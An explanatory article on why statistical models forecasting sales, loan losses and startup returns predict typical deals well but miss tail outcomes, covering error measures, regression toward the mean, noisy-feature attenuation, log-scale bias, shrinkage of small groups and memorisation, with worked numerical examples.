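# Why statistical forecasting models perform well on typical deals but poorly on tail outcomes

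## What a deal forecast predicts and what lies in its tails

A deal forecast estimates how a single transaction will end. Companies use such forecasts to judge which sales will close, banks to judge which borrowers will repay, and investors to judge which startups will pay off. Many of these forecasts come from statistical models fitted to past deals. The models tend to predict common outcomes well and rare ones badly, but the rare ones can account for much of the money. *DIALECTIC* (2026), a paper on evaluating startups by machine, includes an example in a survey table. A 2019 model by Arroyo and colleagues predicted what would happen to startups over three years and was right 82.2% of the time. It correctly identified 95% of the companies to which nothing happened, but only 3% of those that another company bought.

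Some of that weakness comes from faults in the model or its data that can be fixed, but some would remain no matter how well anyone built the model.

### How a deal model is built

A deal-forecasting model is fitted to a table of finished deals. Each row holds one deal's outcome and its features, which are the facts on record before the outcome. Rezazadeh (2020), in *A Generalized Flow for B2B Sales Predictive Modeling*, built a model for a consulting firm that sells to other businesses, using 25,578 sales opportunities that had closed between January 2015 and August 2019. The firm had won about 58% of them. Its sales database recorded 20 variables for each opportunity, including the client, location, project length and contract value. Rezazadeh added summaries of past results, such as the share of earlier deals that the same salesperson had won, and ended up with 137 features.

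A fitting procedure then searches for the rule that forecasts past deals from their features with the smallest average error, usually with a penalty for needless complexity. Rezazadeh used gradient boosting, which builds the rule from small decision trees, adding each one to reduce the error left by the earlier ones. Error can be measured as the squared gap between forecast and result, with a win counted as 1 and a loss as 0. A forecast of 0.7 then has an error of 0.09 if the firm wins the deal and 0.49 if it loses. In the plain version of this average, every deal has the same weight, so a $4,000 job counts as much as a $500,000 one.

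The result is a score for each new deal, which is either the probability of an event, as in this case, or an expected amount of money. Someone still has to decide how high a score must be before the firm counts on the deal. Rezazadeh set this threshold between 0.41 and 0.75, depending on the business segment and contract size.

The firm then used the model for three months, on 846 deals that closed in that time. The model predicted 83% of them correctly, compared with 63% for the salespeople's own estimates. Weighted by contract value, the salespeople were slightly more accurate, at 77% to the model's 75%. That gap is weak evidence, because it comes from one quarter at one firm and a few big contracts could account for it. On an earlier random sample, the model had led by value too, 90% to 74%. Still, a model can be much more accurate by number of deals than by contract value.

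Commercial sales software works similarly, sometimes with little data. Oracle's *How does the opportunity Predicted Win Probability get calculated?* describes a model that retrains every month on the previous three years of data and needs at least 1,000 closed opportunities, including at least 100 won and 100 lost. Oracle warns that these minimums will probably not produce meaningful predictions. Microsoft's *Lead and opportunity scoring* requires only 40 won and 40 lost opportunities from the past two years. Scarce data is normal in this field, and *Sales pipeline win propensity prediction* (Yan, Gong and colleagues, 2015) lists the small number of business-to-business transactions as a difficulty, along with noisy data and fast-changing markets. Its model estimates the chance of a win within a set time window.

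Lenders forecast two things about a loan. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) defines the probability of default as the chance that the borrower fails to pay within a fixed period, and the loss given default as the share of the outstanding amount that the lender never recovers. Multiplying the two by the amount outstanding gives an expected loss. A $200,000 loan with a 5% chance of default and a 40% loss given default has an expected loss of $4,000. Gradient boosting has long been the leading method for such forecasts. In the paper's comparison, newer models pretrained on large collections of mostly artificial tables had the best average results, and the gains were largest where data were scarce or defaults rare.

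A venture investment buys a share in a young company, and the event of interest is usually rarer still. *From Limited Data to Rare-event Prediction* (2025) uses a dataset of 10,825 startup founders, with features such as education, work history and earlier startups. It labels 922 of them, or 8.5%, as successful, meaning that the founder's company went public at a valuation above $500 million, or sold for or raised more than that amount. The unsuccessful companies raised between $100,000 and $4 million. These definitions exclude companies that fall between the two groups, so the success rate for startups at large may differ from 8.5%. In *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation*, Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf are more pessimistic about forecasting startup success, calling the chances unknowable until somebody invests.

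### Averages, probabilities and heavy tails

Suppose an investor puts $1 million into each of ten companies, and they return 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.2, 0.5, 1, 1.3, 3 and 14 million dollars. The mean, the total divided by the number of deals, is $2 million. The median, with half the outcomes on either side, is $350,000. Quantiles extend the same idea to other shares. Nine in ten outcomes are at or below the 90% quantile, which here is $3 million.

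The error a model minimises determines which of these numbers it predicts. If the ten companies looked alike beforehand, a model minimising squared error would forecast the mean, $2 million, for each of them, and one minimising absolute error would forecast the median, $350,000. Both are far below $14 million. The mean may also be a value that rarely occurs. In many of the loan datasets that Baesens and colleagues examined, losses after default cluster near zero and near the full amount. If half the defaulted loans lose nothing and half lose everything, the mean loss is 50%, which matches none of the loans.

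Forecasts of events start from the base rate, the share of all deals in which the event happens. If 30 of 100 past offers led to a sale, the base rate is 30%. Across the 14 default datasets in the same comparison, it ranged from 6.7% to 40%. A model is well calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that of 200 deals scored at 20%, about 40 close. A well-calibrated model can still be useless for choosing among deals. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) simulates companies under specified rules, so each company's exact probability of default can be calculated. In the simulation, 21.1% of companies default. A model that scored every company at 21.1% would be perfectly calibrated, but a lender couldn't use it to tell safer borrowers from riskier ones.

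A distribution is heavy-tailed when very large values are common enough to dominate totals and averages. In the ten-company example, one investment brings in 70% of the money, and without it the mean return falls from $2 million to about $670,000. Human height, by contrast, is not heavy-tailed, and removing the tallest person from a group of ten barely changes the average.

Venture returns look a lot like those of the ten companies. *Venture Outcomes are Even More Skewed Than You Think* (Levine, 2014), an investor's blog post, gives figures from the fund Correlation Ventures on more than 21,000 financings between 2004 and 2013. It reports that 65% returned less than the money invested, 10% returned at least five times the money and 4% at least ten times. The figures count financings, and one company can have several. *The Markets Are Great . . . but Venture Outcomes Haven’t Changed Much*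 (Levine, 2019) gives almost the same results from a later run of the same source's data.

*Venture Capital Portfolio Construction and the Main Factors Impacting the Optimal Strategy* (2023) fits a power law to data of this sort, with an exponent of 2.05 and a minimum return of 0.35 times the investment. Under that curve the share of investments that return more than x times the money is

(0.35 / x)^1.05

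so each doubling of the return roughly halves the share of investments that reach it, however far out one goes. About 3% exceed ten times. The median works out at about 0.7 times the money. The mean is harder to pin down, because it depends on where the curve stops: about 1.6 if one leaves out returns above 50 times, and about 2.4 if one leaves out only those above 1,000 times. The paper concedes that the curve has no upper limit and that real returns do, with observed maximums anywhere from 50 to 1,000 times. It also concedes that most losing investments return nothing at all, where the curve would have them return at least 0.35. Even so, the arithmetic shows how an investor with thousands of past deals on file could know the median well and the mean badly.

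### Unusual deals and extreme outcomes

"Tail" can refer to rare features or to rare results. An unusual deal is one whose known features are rare or absent in the training data, and anyone with access to the data can check for that before signing. Rezazadeh included a measure of this among the 137 features: the distance between a contract's value and the values of won deals with the same salesperson, location and so on. An extreme outcome is a result far from the typical one, such as a very large gain or loss, and is known only afterwards. Ordinary and unusual deals both produce typical and extreme outcomes.

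| | Ordinary outcome | Extreme outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Features common in the training data** | A repeat client orders a standard $50,000 project and pays for it. | A salaried borrower with a clean record takes out a standard loan, falls ill a year later and repays almost nothing. |
| **Features rare or absent in the training data** | A bank makes its first loan to a satellite operator, which repays on schedule. | An investor backs a company in a field with no earlier startups and gets back 100 times the money. |

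A firm can identify the deals in the bottom row in advance and send them to a person, a step called referral. A loan to a borrower who later falls ill is harder to catch, because nothing in the application distinguishes it from thousands of loans that went well. A check for unusual features will therefore pass it.

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, studied similar cases, with school grades in place of deals. Hundreds of researchers had tried to predict children's grades at age 15 from 12,942 survey answers collected up to age nine. On a scale where zero means guessing the average for everyone and one means perfect prediction, the best attempt reached 0.19. The team then interviewed 40 of the families, deliberately including many whose children had done much better or worse than predicted. One boy, Charles,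 had a predicted grade average of 3.15 and an actual one of 1.75. During the term those grades came from, years after the last survey answer, he had been attending an online school from the basement, where he often played video games. In other cases, the decisive fact already existed when the survey data were collected, but nobody had asked about it or the survey had recorded it too coarsely.

The three explanations also apply to loans and sales, although the 0.19 does not. For example, a client's chief executive might resign after the quote goes out, or a loan form might have no question about debts the borrower has guaranteed for a relative. A field marked "limited access to refinancing" might cover both a company with one reluctant bank and a company with none.

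### Which misses are unavoidable

Lundberg and colleagues call cases observationally identical when they share the same values on every recorded feature. A model has to give all such cases the same score. Under squared error the best score is their true average outcome, and the expected error of any forecast f then splits into two parts:

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E[Y | X])²]

Y is the outcome and X is the set of features. The first term on the right is the irreducible error, the spread of outcomes among cases with the same features. The second is the learning error, the distance between the model's score and the true average outcome for those cases.

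Suppose that five of 100 identical-looking loans of $100,000 each lose everything and the other 95 lose nothing. The best forecast is a loss of $5,000 per loan. It misses each of the five bad loans by $95,000, but the forecast isn't defective. Forecasts that lie nearer the average than the outcomes do are an instance of regression toward the mean. If a faulty model predicts $8,000 instead, the irreducible part of its mean squared error is 475 million and the learning part is 9 million, so repairing the model would cut the total by less than 2%. The repair is still well worth making, because the faulty model predicts losses of $800,000 on the whole group instead of $500,000, which is enough to ruin the pricing of the loans.

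Explaining a model's misses on deals means separating those that even the best possible forecast would make from those caused by faults in the data, the training or the use of the model. Too few recorded defaults would be a fault in the data, and a rule too simple to capture how two features combine would be a fault in training. Applying a model to deals it does not fit is a fault in use, so Oracle advises customers to exclude sales that follow a completely different process.

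*On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (Yan and Rahal, 2024) argues that irreducible error is always relative to the information available. The simulated companies of Dai and colleagues illustrate this. The best possible classifier misjudges 2.6% of companies when all eight financial factors are visible, 10.8% when the cash buffer is hidden, and 16.7% when upcoming loan repayments are hidden too. Calling every company safe would be wrong 21.1% of the time. These percentages are no guide to real lending, because the researchers invented the rules of the simulation. More information reduces the lowest possible error, but a model's actual error may still be well above it. Models trained on 50 examples fell furthest short of the best possible accuracy when all the factors were visible.

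*Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019) expresses this gap as a ratio, the reduction in error that a model achieves divided by the largest reduction possible with the same features. With the cash buffer hidden, a model that misjudged 14% of the companies would have removed 7.1 of the 10.3 percentage points of error it could have removed, or 69%. On real deals, nobody knows the lowest possible error exactly, so the denominator is an estimate.

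A hypothetical sales team has 100 open deals, 95 worth $50,000 each and five worth $2 million each. Given everything the team has on record, each deal has a 30% chance of closing, and the model gives each one a score of 30%. The model therefore has no learning error, but the five large deals can still make actual revenue differ greatly from the forecast.

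## Why predictions are pulled toward the typical outcome

The sales team's scores of 30% lie between the two possible results of a deal, 0 for a loss and 1 for a win. Forecasts of amounts also tend to lie nearer the middle than the outcomes do, even when the model has no faults. This happens because of the error measure that fitting minimises and the part of the outcome that the features don't explain. Noise in the features pulls the forecasts further toward the middle. Training on logarithms, which is common for amounts of money, can cut the forecasts by another two-thirds, though this reduction is avoidable.

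### What each error measure aims at

A model must give the same prediction to all deals with identical features. Under squared error, the best prediction is the group's mean outcome, because any other number adds learning error without changing the irreducible error. When the outcome is yes or no, the mean is the probability of a yes, and squared error is often called the Brier score (*Generic Conditions for Forecast Dominance*, 2018).

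Under absolute error, by contrast, the best forecast is the median. Raising c by one dollar adds a dollar of error for every deal that ends below c and removes a dollar for every deal that ends above it, so a higher c reduces the total error as long as more than half of the deals end above it. How far above c those deals end does not affect the best forecast. In the earlier example of ten investments, the top return could rise from $14 million to $1.4 billion, and the best forecast would still be $350,000.

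Confusing the mean with the median can reverse a ranking of forecasters. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) simulated 100,000 days of a volatile asset whose value averaged about 1. One forecaster knew the process behind the values and predicted the true mean for each day, while another predicted 0.05 every day. The informed forecaster had the lower squared error, 5.07 against 7.61. But the constant forecast had a slightly lower absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97, because the values were so skewed that each day's median was only 0.455 times its mean.

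The constant forecast did about 18 times better on absolute percentage error, which divides the size of each miss by the actual value. On this measure, a forecast that is too low cannot be wrong by more than 100%, but one that is too high can be wrong by thousands of per cent when the outcome is tiny. Gneiting cites three surveys of businesses, from 1995 to 2007, in which 44% to 52% of respondents used percentage error and 6% to 10% used squared error. A firm that chooses its forecasting model by percentage error will tend to choose one that forecasts low.

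The mean is also the best forecast under many other error measures. *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (2026) describes a family of these measures, the Bregman class. Replacing squared error with another member of this class changes how much particular misses count, but the best forecast is still the mean.

### Why the best forecasts vary less than outcomes

The law of total variance divides the spread of outcomes into two parts:

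Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | X]) + E[Var(Y | X)]

Y is again the outcome and X is the set of features. The first term on the right is the variance of the best forecasts under squared error, and the second is the irreducible error. Unless the features fully determine the outcome, the second term is positive, so the best forecasts vary less than the outcomes.

The first term divided by the total is the share of variance that the best forecasts explain. The best attempt at predicting school grades reached 0.19 on this scale. The standard deviation of the forecasts is the standard deviation of the outcomes times the square root of the share of variance explained.

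Suppose outcomes follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a model explains 25% of their variance. Its forecasts then have a standard deviation of 0.5, so about 95% of them lie between −1 and +1, compared with −2 and +2 for outcomes. Each outcome is the forecast P plus a surprise, which has mean 0 and variance 0.75 and is unrelated to P.

Now pick out the deals that ended at +3. Their average forecast is

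E[P | Y = 3] = (Cov(P, Y) / Var(Y)) × 3 = 0.25 × 3 = 0.75

Y is P plus something unrelated to P, so their covariance equals the variance of P, which is 0.25. Forecasts for these deals vary, but 95% of them lie between about −0.1 and +1.6, and only about one in ten million is as high as +3. A result that good usually takes both promising features and a lot of luck, and the forecast can reflect only the features.

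Deals with a forecast of +1, by contrast, end at +1 on average. Their outcomes vary around the forecast with a standard deviation of 0.866, so an outcome of +3 is 2.31 standard deviations above it. About 1.05% of these deals exceed +3, compared with 0.135% of all deals. A forecast of +1 thus makes an outcome above +3 nearly eight times as likely, but about 99 in 100 such deals still fall short of it.

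In a million deals of this kind, about 1,350 end above +3, about 22,750 have forecasts above +1, and about 460 are in both groups. The top 2.3% of forecasts therefore includes a third of the biggest winners, which is a good result for a model that explains a quarter of the variance. But about 98% of the deals in that top 2.3% don't reach +3.

This model is calibrated, meaning that among deals with the same forecast, the average outcome equals the forecast. Sorting past deals by outcome still makes it look biased, because its forecasts were too low for nearly all of the best deals and too high for nearly all of the worst. A forecaster judged only on extreme outcomes would look bad for the same reason. The apparent bias disappears when the deals are sorted by forecast instead.

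The same pattern appears in astronomy. In *Predicting the global far-infrared SED of galaxies via machine learning techniques*, Dobbels, Baes and colleagues (2019) used a neural network to estimate the far-infrared brightness of 4,333 galaxies from their brightness at shorter wavelengths. A line fitted to predict the true values from the network's estimates had a slope of 1.0, as expected for a calibrated model, but a line fitted to predict the estimates from the true values had a slope below 1. They attribute the difference to information missing from the inputs and advise against correcting it.

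For any calibrated model, the slope of that second line equals the share of variance explained. This holds for any distribution with finite variance, not only the normal. The probabilities in the example depend more on the distribution. With heavy-tailed outcomes, a result far above the forecast can be much more common than 1%. Without a cap on returns, the power law for venture returns in the previous section has infinite variance, so "25% of the variance" would be meaningless.

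### Noisy inputs

Many features of a deal are rough measurements. A client's stated budget may be a guess, and a borrower may round up their income. Ting (2025), in *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values*, derives how much such noise pulls a model's predictions toward the average. The paper's examples are from astronomy, but the algebra applies to any noisy feature.

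Let x be the true value of a feature and let the outcome be y = βx, with both measured from their averages. The database holds x plus an error that is unrelated to x. Write σ_range for the standard deviation of the true values and σ_x for that of the errors. The slope that minimises squared error is the covariance of the recorded feature with the outcome, divided by the variance of the recorded feature:

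slope = βσ_range² / (σ_range² + σ_x²) = β × 1 / (1 + (σ_x / σ_range)²)

The noise widens the spread of the recorded feature but doesn't change its covariance with the outcome, so the fitted line is too flat. Its slope is the true slope multiplied by the attenuation factor. When the standard deviation of the true values is ten times that of the errors, the factor is 0.99 and has little effect. When the two standard deviations are equal, the factor is 0.5, and the predictions have half the spread of the true outcomes, apart from the noise they inherit from the feature.

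The formula doesn't include the number of training examples, and Ting concludes that neither more data nor more accurate records of the outcomes can fix the problem. In simulations, larger samples only brought the estimated factor closer to its theoretical value. More complex models have the same problem. In a sequel, *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II* (2025), Ting trained a neural network with more than 4,000 adjustable weights on 1,000 examples of a straight-line relationship. Its predictions shrank as much as those of ordinary linear regression, by factors of about 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 as the noise increased. Changing the penalty on large weights made no difference.

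Whether this shrinkage is a bias, as Ting calls it, depends on what the forecaster wants to know. Suppose clients' true budgets average $100,000 with a standard deviation of $20,000, and clients spend exactly their budgets. The budgets they state to the salesperson contain errors that also have a standard deviation of $20,000, and budgets and errors are both normally distributed. The attenuation factor is then 0.5, so a client who states $140,000 gets a forecast of $120,000.

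Clients whose true budget is $140,000 state $140,000 on average, so their forecasts average $120,000, which is $20,000 too low. Ting measures this gap by holding the true value fixed and averaging over the errors in recording it. But the seller doesn't know anyone's true budget. Many of the clients who state $140,000 have overstated, and the true budgets of the whole group average $120,000, so the forecast is right on average given the information the seller has.

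This forecast is also the most accurate one available. Its mean squared error is 200 million, a typical miss of about $14,100. Forecasting each client's stated budget would produce a mean squared error of 400 million, a typical miss of $20,000, and so would ignoring the stated budgets and forecasting $100,000 for everybody.

Fitting produces the flattened slope because that slope minimises squared error for the feature as recorded. As long as new deals carry the same sort of noise as the training data, no other linear rule does better. In the budget example, the factor of 0.5 is also the share of the variance in spending that stated budgets explain, so attenuation here is the same thing as regression toward the mean. Ting is right that more data won't remove it, because the records never contained the missing information.

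Undoing the shrinkage can still be right when the aim is to describe a population. An astronomer counting very metal-poor stars, which are among the rarest, will count too few if the model moves most of their estimates toward the average. A lender using such a model would likewise undercount borrowers with very low true incomes.

The sequel offers a correction called LatentNN, which estimates the true value of each noisy input along with the network's weights. When the noise was as large as the spread of the true values, LatentNN raised the slope of predictions against true values from 0.5 to about 1. However, Ting tuned LatentNN to get that slope as high as possible and tuned the ordinary network to get the lowest error on data kept out of training, which is a different goal. On new inputs with the same noise, the corrected straight line would treat each input as accurate, like the seller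 who takes every client at their word, and its mean squared error would be twice that of the flattened line.

Noise causes a fixable error when its level differs between training and use. *Prediction in Measurement Error Models* (2024) criticizes earlier work for often estimating a model from noisy data and then predicting for cases measured without error, which is a different task. Suppose the seller trains on stated budgets and later starts verifying them. A client with a verified budget of $140,000 will spend $140,000, but the old model still forecasts $120,000. Retraining on verified budgets fixes this. The opposite mistake is to train on audited accounts and then use applicants' own figures, which makes the forecasts too extreme.

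### Forecasts built on logarithms

Deal sizes often range from a few thousand dollars to many millions, so modellers often train on the logarithm of the amount to keep a few huge deals from dominating the fit. They then convert the result back to dollars. Dobbels and colleagues also trained on logarithms, noting that neural networks often struggle with values that span several orders of magnitude.

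When deals vary in value, converting their average logarithm back to dollars gives a figure lower than their average value. If half of a group of similar deals bring in $10,000 each and the other half $1 million each, their base-10 logarithms are 4 and 6. The average logarithm is 5, which converts back to $100,000, but the average deal is worth $505,000.

A lognormal amount is one whose logarithm follows a normal distribution. If the natural logarithm has mean μ and standard deviation s, then

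median = e^μ and mean = e^(μ + s²/2)

A model that minimises squared error on the logarithms predicts μ, and converting μ back gives the median. With s = 1.5, the mean is e^1.125, or 3.08 times the median, so the converted forecast is about a third of the mean. Here s measures the spread among deals with the same features. If the logarithms of all deals have a standard deviation of 1.5 and the features explain a quarter of their variance, the converted forecast is about 43% of the mean.

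For a group of similar deals with s = 1.5 and a median of $100,000, the best forecast depends on the error measure as follows.

| Error measure | What the best forecast is | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error in dollars | Mean | $308,000 |
| Absolute error in dollars | Median | $100,000 |
| Squared error on logarithms, converted back | Median | $100,000 |
| Absolute percentage error | Well below the median | $10,500 |
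| An error nine times as costly per dollar for forecasts that are too low | 90% quantile | $684,000 |

The $10,500 follows from a rule in Gneiting's paper. Under percentage error, the best forecast is the median of the distribution obtained by dividing each outcome's probability by its size and rescaling. Each of the five numbers is the correct answer to some question, but adding up medians to get expected revenue is a mistake. For 100 such deals, the medians would total $10 million, while the expected revenue is $30.8 million.

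If the amounts are lognormal, the firm can easily correct this fault by multiplying each converted forecast by e^(s²/2). To avoid relying on that assumption, it can instead divide the actual amount of each past deal by its converted forecast, then multiply new forecasts by the average of these ratios. This works as long as the ratios are distributed similarly for all kinds of deals. When the amounts have very heavy tails, a handful of past deals will determine the average, so the correction becomes uncertain.

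Correcting for skewed outcomes is harder when the features are noisy. *An Unbiased Predictor for Skewed Response Variable with Measurement Error in Covariate* (2023) addresses both problems. In its simulations, a predictor that accounted for the noise had the lowest mean squared error of the four compared. These results show that the method can work, but they give little evidence of how much it would improve forecasts for real deals.

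Correcting the conversion makes the forecast total right on average, but it can't identify which deal will be the huge one. If every deal in the group is forecast at $308,000, 77% come in below that figure, which may look like chronic optimism to the people who work on them. One deal in 100 is worth more than about $3.3 million, over ten times its forecast.

### Why stretching the forecasts backfires

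If a model is always too low on the best deals, it seems natural to spread its forecasts out. Take a calibrated forecast P, measured from the average, and multiply it by some number k. The mean squared error becomes

E[(Y − kP)²] = E[(Y − P)²] + (k − 1)² Var(P)

In the example with normally distributed outcomes, multiplying every forecast by k gives an error of 0.75 + 0.25(k − 1)². Doubling the forecasts gives them the same spread as the outcomes but raises the error from 0.75 to 1.00, the same error as forecasting zero for every deal. Raising the average forecast for the +3 deals to +3 requires k = 4, which increases the error to 3.00. Deals originally forecast at +1 would then be forecast at +4, but their outcomes would still average +1.

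The formula assumes that the model is calibrated, and real models sometimes aren't. For instance, too strong a penalty for complexity can shrink forecasts more than the missing information warrants. If it halves all the forecasts in the example, the error rises from 0.75 to about 0.81, and doubling them brings the error back to 0.75.

A firm can find out which situation it is in by taking deals that were not in the training data and fitting a line that predicts their outcomes from their forecasts. A slope near 1 means the spread of the forecasts is about right, even if the forecasts for the biggest winners look low. A slope of 1.3 means the forecasts are too compressed, and stretching them by 30% around the average would help. A slope below 1 means they are too spread out. The test mostly reflects ordinary deals, since they make up most of the data, so a model can pass it and still be badly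 wrong about a small group of large deals.

### Better features and whole distributions

The surest way to make forecasts justifiably more varied is to explain more of the outcome. If better features raised the share of variance explained from 25% to 50%, the average forecast for a +3 deal would rise from 0.75 to 1.5. The top 2.3% of forecasts would contain about two-thirds of the deals that end above +3, up from a third. Even with this large improvement, roughly 96% of the deals in that group would still fall short of +3, so most of the uncertainty would remain.

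New features can come from recording facts that nobody recorded before, or from recording known facts more precisely. Measuring a noisy feature several times also helps. Averaging n measurements with unrelated errors changes the attenuation factor to 1 / (1 + (σ_x / σ_range)² / n). In the budget example, four such measurements would raise it from 0.5 to 0.8. They might be the client's own statement, last year's spending, a supplier's estimate and a published budget. Four guesses by the same salesperson would help much less, because their errors would be similar.

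Ting found a similar gain in simulated starlight. At a high noise level, the attenuation factor was 0.63 for a model using ten wavelengths and 0.85 for one using 100. All of those wavelengths responded to the same chemical property of the star. Adding features did not change the factor when they measured separate things that each contributed to the outcome.

Changing the type of model may help less. On the logarithmic scale that Dobbels and colleagues used, the typical error was 0.24 for a linear model, 0.21 for a random forest (which averages many decision trees) and 0.19 for the neural network. Combining several models barely improved on the neural network. This is one dataset about galaxies, and a more flexible model may help more on other problems, but no model can recover information that the features lack.

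A model can also predict a range of outcomes with their probabilities instead of a single number. Two deals can both have a forecast of +1 but different chances of a large gain. If the surprises for the first deal have a standard deviation of 0.866, as before, its chance of ending above +3 is 1.05%. If those for the second have a standard deviation of 1.5, its chance is about 9%. An investor looking for rare large gains would much prefer the second deal, but couldn't identify it from the single-number forecasts.

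One way to predict such ranges is to train a model for several quantiles, using error measures like the last one in the table. Dobbels and colleagues instead trained a second neural network to estimate the variance of the error for each galaxy. Its loss function penalises large misses less when the predicted variance is high, but it also penalises high variance itself, so predicting a high variance for every galaxy doesn't reduce the loss. The first variance estimates were too small, because predictions are usually better on the training data than on new cases. The team therefore used galaxies kept out of training to scale the estimates up, by a factor of less than 1.4. After that, the squared errors on the test galaxies matched the predicted variances almost exactly on average.

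That check measures the typical size of the errors, so passing it does not guarantee accuracy in the far tail. The network modeled errors as normally distributed on the logarithmic scale. A firm that did the same for deals with heavier-tailed outcomes would understate the chance of very large results, even if every variance were correct. The variances also left out the uncertainty from having too little training data. Dobbels and colleagues judged this uncertainty small for their galaxies because differently built networks gave similar predictions, but a firm with a dozen large deals on file could not assume the same.

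## Why models learn little from rare examples

A dozen large deals are weak evidence about the next one, and no training method can change that. Ordinary training also wastes some of this evidence, because it minimises the average error across all deals, and a dozen deals barely affect that average. Modellers can correct for this, but doing so often makes forecasts for ordinary deals less accurate.

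### How a small group loses its influence

Suppose a firm has pursued 10,000 deals, 20 of them government contracts. It won 8 of the 20, or 40%, and 10% of the rest. A model that forecasts 10% for every deal has an average squared error of 0.0905. Raising the forecast for government contracts to 40% reduces the error by 0.2%, to 0.0903. If half of the deals were government contracts, the same correction would reduce the error by about a fifth.

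A penalty for complexity can easily outweigh a 0.2% improvement. Take a model that starts from the overall win rate m and adds an adjustment a for the n deals in some group. A common form of regularisation, the general name for such penalties, chooses the a that minimises

Σ(yᵢ − m − a)² + ka²

Here yᵢ is 1 for a won deal and 0 for a lost one, and k is the strength of the penalty. The sum is smallest when a equals the gap between the group's own win rate ȳ and m, while the penalty is smallest when a is zero. Setting the derivative to zero gives the compromise:

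a = n / (n + k) × (ȳ − m)

With 20 government contracts and k = 100, the group's own record gets 17% of the weight and the overall rate gets 83%, so the forecast is 15%. With 2,000 contracts and the same two rates, the group's own record would get 95% of the weight and the forecast would be about 39%. Decision trees limit the influence of small groups more crudely. If the settings require at least 50 deals in each final group, a tree has to pool the 20 government contracts with at least 30 other deals.

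Pulling small groups toward the overall rate makes sense because their observed rates are noisy. The standard error of a rate p estimated from n deals is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a 10% rate and 100 deals, that is 3 percentage points, so an estimate of 5% or 15% would be unremarkable. With 20 deals the standard error is 6.7 points, and about one in eight groups with a true rate of 10% will have no wins. If a model used each small group's observed rate as its forecast, the forecasts would often reflect chance. The pull is regression toward the mean, applied to groups instead of single deals.

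The best k depends on how much the true win rates differ between groups. If those rates have mean m and standard deviation τ, the best k is m(1 − m)/τ² − 1. For an overall rate of 10% and a τ of 3 percentage points, k is about 100. For a τ of 10 percentage points, k is 8, so 20 deals would get 71% of the weight, and the forecast for government contracts would be 31%.

Modellers usually choose the k that gives the lowest average error on deals kept out of training, and the common groups dominate that average too. If most groups differ little and government contracts differ a lot, a k of 100 will work well for nearly every deal but badly understate how much the contracts differ. The modeller can fix this by applying a weaker penalty to that one feature. But a 40% rate from 20 deals has a standard error of 11 points regardless of how the model is fitted, and only data from more contracts will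 reduce it.

### The case for memorising single examples

Feldman (2019) argues in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that accurate models often have to memorise labels, even for examples that look like outliers. A model memorises an example's label if it gives the right label after training on that example but probably wouldn't have without it.

In this argument, the data is a mixture of many subgroups, a few common and most rare. In a dataset of n examples, some subgroups will appear exactly once. Memorising that single example is useful if the subgroup makes up about one in n of all cases, because more of its members will probably turn up later, but it helps very little if the subgroup is far rarer. The learner can't tell from one example how rare the subgroup is, so it has to memorise both kinds to get the benefit from the more common kind. When the subgroup frequencies have a long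 tail, the subgroups with frequencies near one in n together make up a substantial share of all cases.

Feldman's theorem puts a price on failing to do so:

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × (expected number of one-off examples the model gets wrong)

The factor τ₁ is a subgroup's expected share of all cases, given that it appeared once in the data. Feldman considers 50,000 examples and 50,000 subgroups, where the i-th most common subgroup has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are then one-offs, and τ₁ is about 0.47/50,000. With ten equally common labels, the best achievable error is about 15%, and a model that doesn't fit the one-offs has an error about 7 percentage points higher.

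The evidence comes mostly from images. Feldman cites experiments with a privacy technique that limits any single example's influence on a model. Accuracy fell from 99.2% to 98% on handwritten digits and from 92.8% to 82.7% on a harder set of digit images. Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang later found that removing memorised examples from the training data significantly reduced accuracy. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) extended the tests to language tasks. According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), it is still unclear how far the theory applies to more typical datasets.

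Feldman's basic model assumes that every member of a subgroup has the same label, just as every photograph of a rare bird species shows that species. Deals often break this assumption, since a firm that wins one government contract may lose the next. Feldman also covers unreliable labels, but there, the smaller the recorded label's lead in probability over the next likeliest label, the less accuracy a model loses by not memorising it. In the shrinkage formula, a single deal gets a weight of 11% when k is 8 and 1% when k is 100. One deal deserves nearly full weight only when k is close to zero because the group almost completely determines the result, as it might for a type of client that the law bars from buying.

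Errors in the records make rare examples even harder to learn from. *SoK* (2023), a review of memorisation research, points out that during training a mislabelled example is statistically indistinguishable from a useful example of a rare subgroup. A person can sometimes tell them apart, for instance by checking whether a $5 million sale was really a $50,000 sale with extra zeros.

### Large errors at rare values

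Rare outcomes cause similar problems to rare groups. Puetz, Brandt and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Blind Spots in Deep Imbalanced Regression Evaluation*, measured how much worse neural networks do at rare values of the quantity they predict. The nine tasks use sensor data rather than deals, and include estimating heart rate, tyre temperature, battery charge and air pollution from other measurements. For each task, they trained the same type of network ten times with different random seeds, which determine things like the starting weights.

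Besides the ordinary mean absolute error, they calculated a balanced version. This divides the range of actual values into K intervals of equal width, takes the average error within each, and then averages the K results:

balanced error = (1/K) Σₖ (average of |yᵢ − ŷᵢ| over the cases in interval k)

Suppose a model misses 990 small deals by $10,000 each and ten large ones by $500,000 each. Its ordinary mean absolute error is $14,900. With one interval for each kind of deal, the balanced error is $255,000.

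The gap between the ordinary and balanced errors was largest in the pollution tasks. For PM10, a measure of airborne particles, the balanced error was 242.1, over four times the ordinary error of 54.7. At readings above 600, which would call for public health warnings, the network did little better than forecasting the median every time. For battery charge, whose values were spread much more evenly, the balanced error was only 6% above the ordinary one.

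Some of that gap would remain even with the best possible forecast, because sorting cases by outcome makes it look biased at the extremes. The 242.1 therefore includes error from what the network failed to learn and error from information missing from the sensor readings, and we can't tell from the balanced error how much comes from each.

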